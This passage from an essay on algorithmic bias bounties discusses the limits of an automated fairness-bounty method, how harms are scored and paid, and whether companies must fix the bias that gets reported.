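where U is the maximum number of submissions and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of error and a threshold of one point, that is about 690 million people. Globus-Harris and colleagues say that more advanced methods would improve the figure, which in this case means dividing it by ten. In their own experiment with New York employment data, they set aside a fifth of 196,966 records for testing. An organizer can run the program on ordinary amounts of data, but without the full mathematical guarantee.

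For the hiring model, the result depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose the vendor knows which applicants would be good at the job, and its model judges 75% of men and 72.5% of women correctly. If half the applicants are women, a participant who submits a model that judges 75% of women correctly reduces the overall error by 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 percentage points. The program would accept the submission, and the model would become equally accurate for both sexes.

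A real vendor is more likely to have records of whom its customers hired in the past. Judged against those records, a model that copies the customers' preference for men would count as accurate. A submission that selected more women would disagree with the records more often, so the program would reject it. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct bias that comes from collecting the wrong data. The algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were had the same kind of problem, since it predicted their costs fairly well.

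The threshold also excludes small groups. If a group makes up less than 1% of applicants, no submission for it can reach the one-point threshold, even if the new model never makes a mistake. The organizer can lower the threshold, but halving it means the proof requires a sample eight times as large. Twitter's judges made a similar choice when they scored harms higher for affecting more people.

### Scores, pay and the duty to fix

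Khlaaf criticized a plan for AI bounties because it ranked harms with threat scores. Twitter's judges met part of her objection by leaving exploitability out of the score for ordinary pictures. Their scores were still subjective, and the Algorithmic Justice League wanted better reasons for the weight given to each kind of harm. Globus-Harris and colleagues' program doesn't need judges, but it can only count errors.

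Another objection is that bounties get a lot of work for very little money. The DEF CON payouts averaged about $15 per participant, and most people who enter such contests win nothing. Supporters can reply that security researchers also gain practice and a reputation. Bugcrowd, which handled the DEF CON reports, gives people with a good record access to better bounties, and McGregor and colleagues say this motivated some participants.

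A rejected job applicant gains little from a reputation as a hacker, and she can't build the better hiring model that the automated bounty would require. Kucenko and colleagues want organizers to lower the technical requirements so that people who can't write code can take part. The Algorithmic Justice League's guide to designing bounties describes contracts and regular employment as alternatives that pay people whether or not they find anything. Paying affected people by contract would meet the objection better than larger prizes, but it would cost the company more and make the testers more dependent on it.

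The most serious objection to bounties is that they don't oblige a company to fix the flaws people report. A company can ignore a security report too, but it knows attackers may read about the flaw when the researcher publishes it. A company that ignores a report of bias has less to fear, unless its customers, reporters or a court take an interest.

Supporters of bounties can answer that a company can no longer claim ignorance once it has received a report. If a submission to the automated bounty selected women more fairly without losing accuracy, an employer's refusal to adopt it might lose it an American disparate-impact case. In Europe, a report of the gap could trigger the vendor's duty to tell the authorities about a serious incident, once that duty applies. The law creates both risks with or without a bounty, but they give a cautious company's lawyers a reason to advise against holding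 one.
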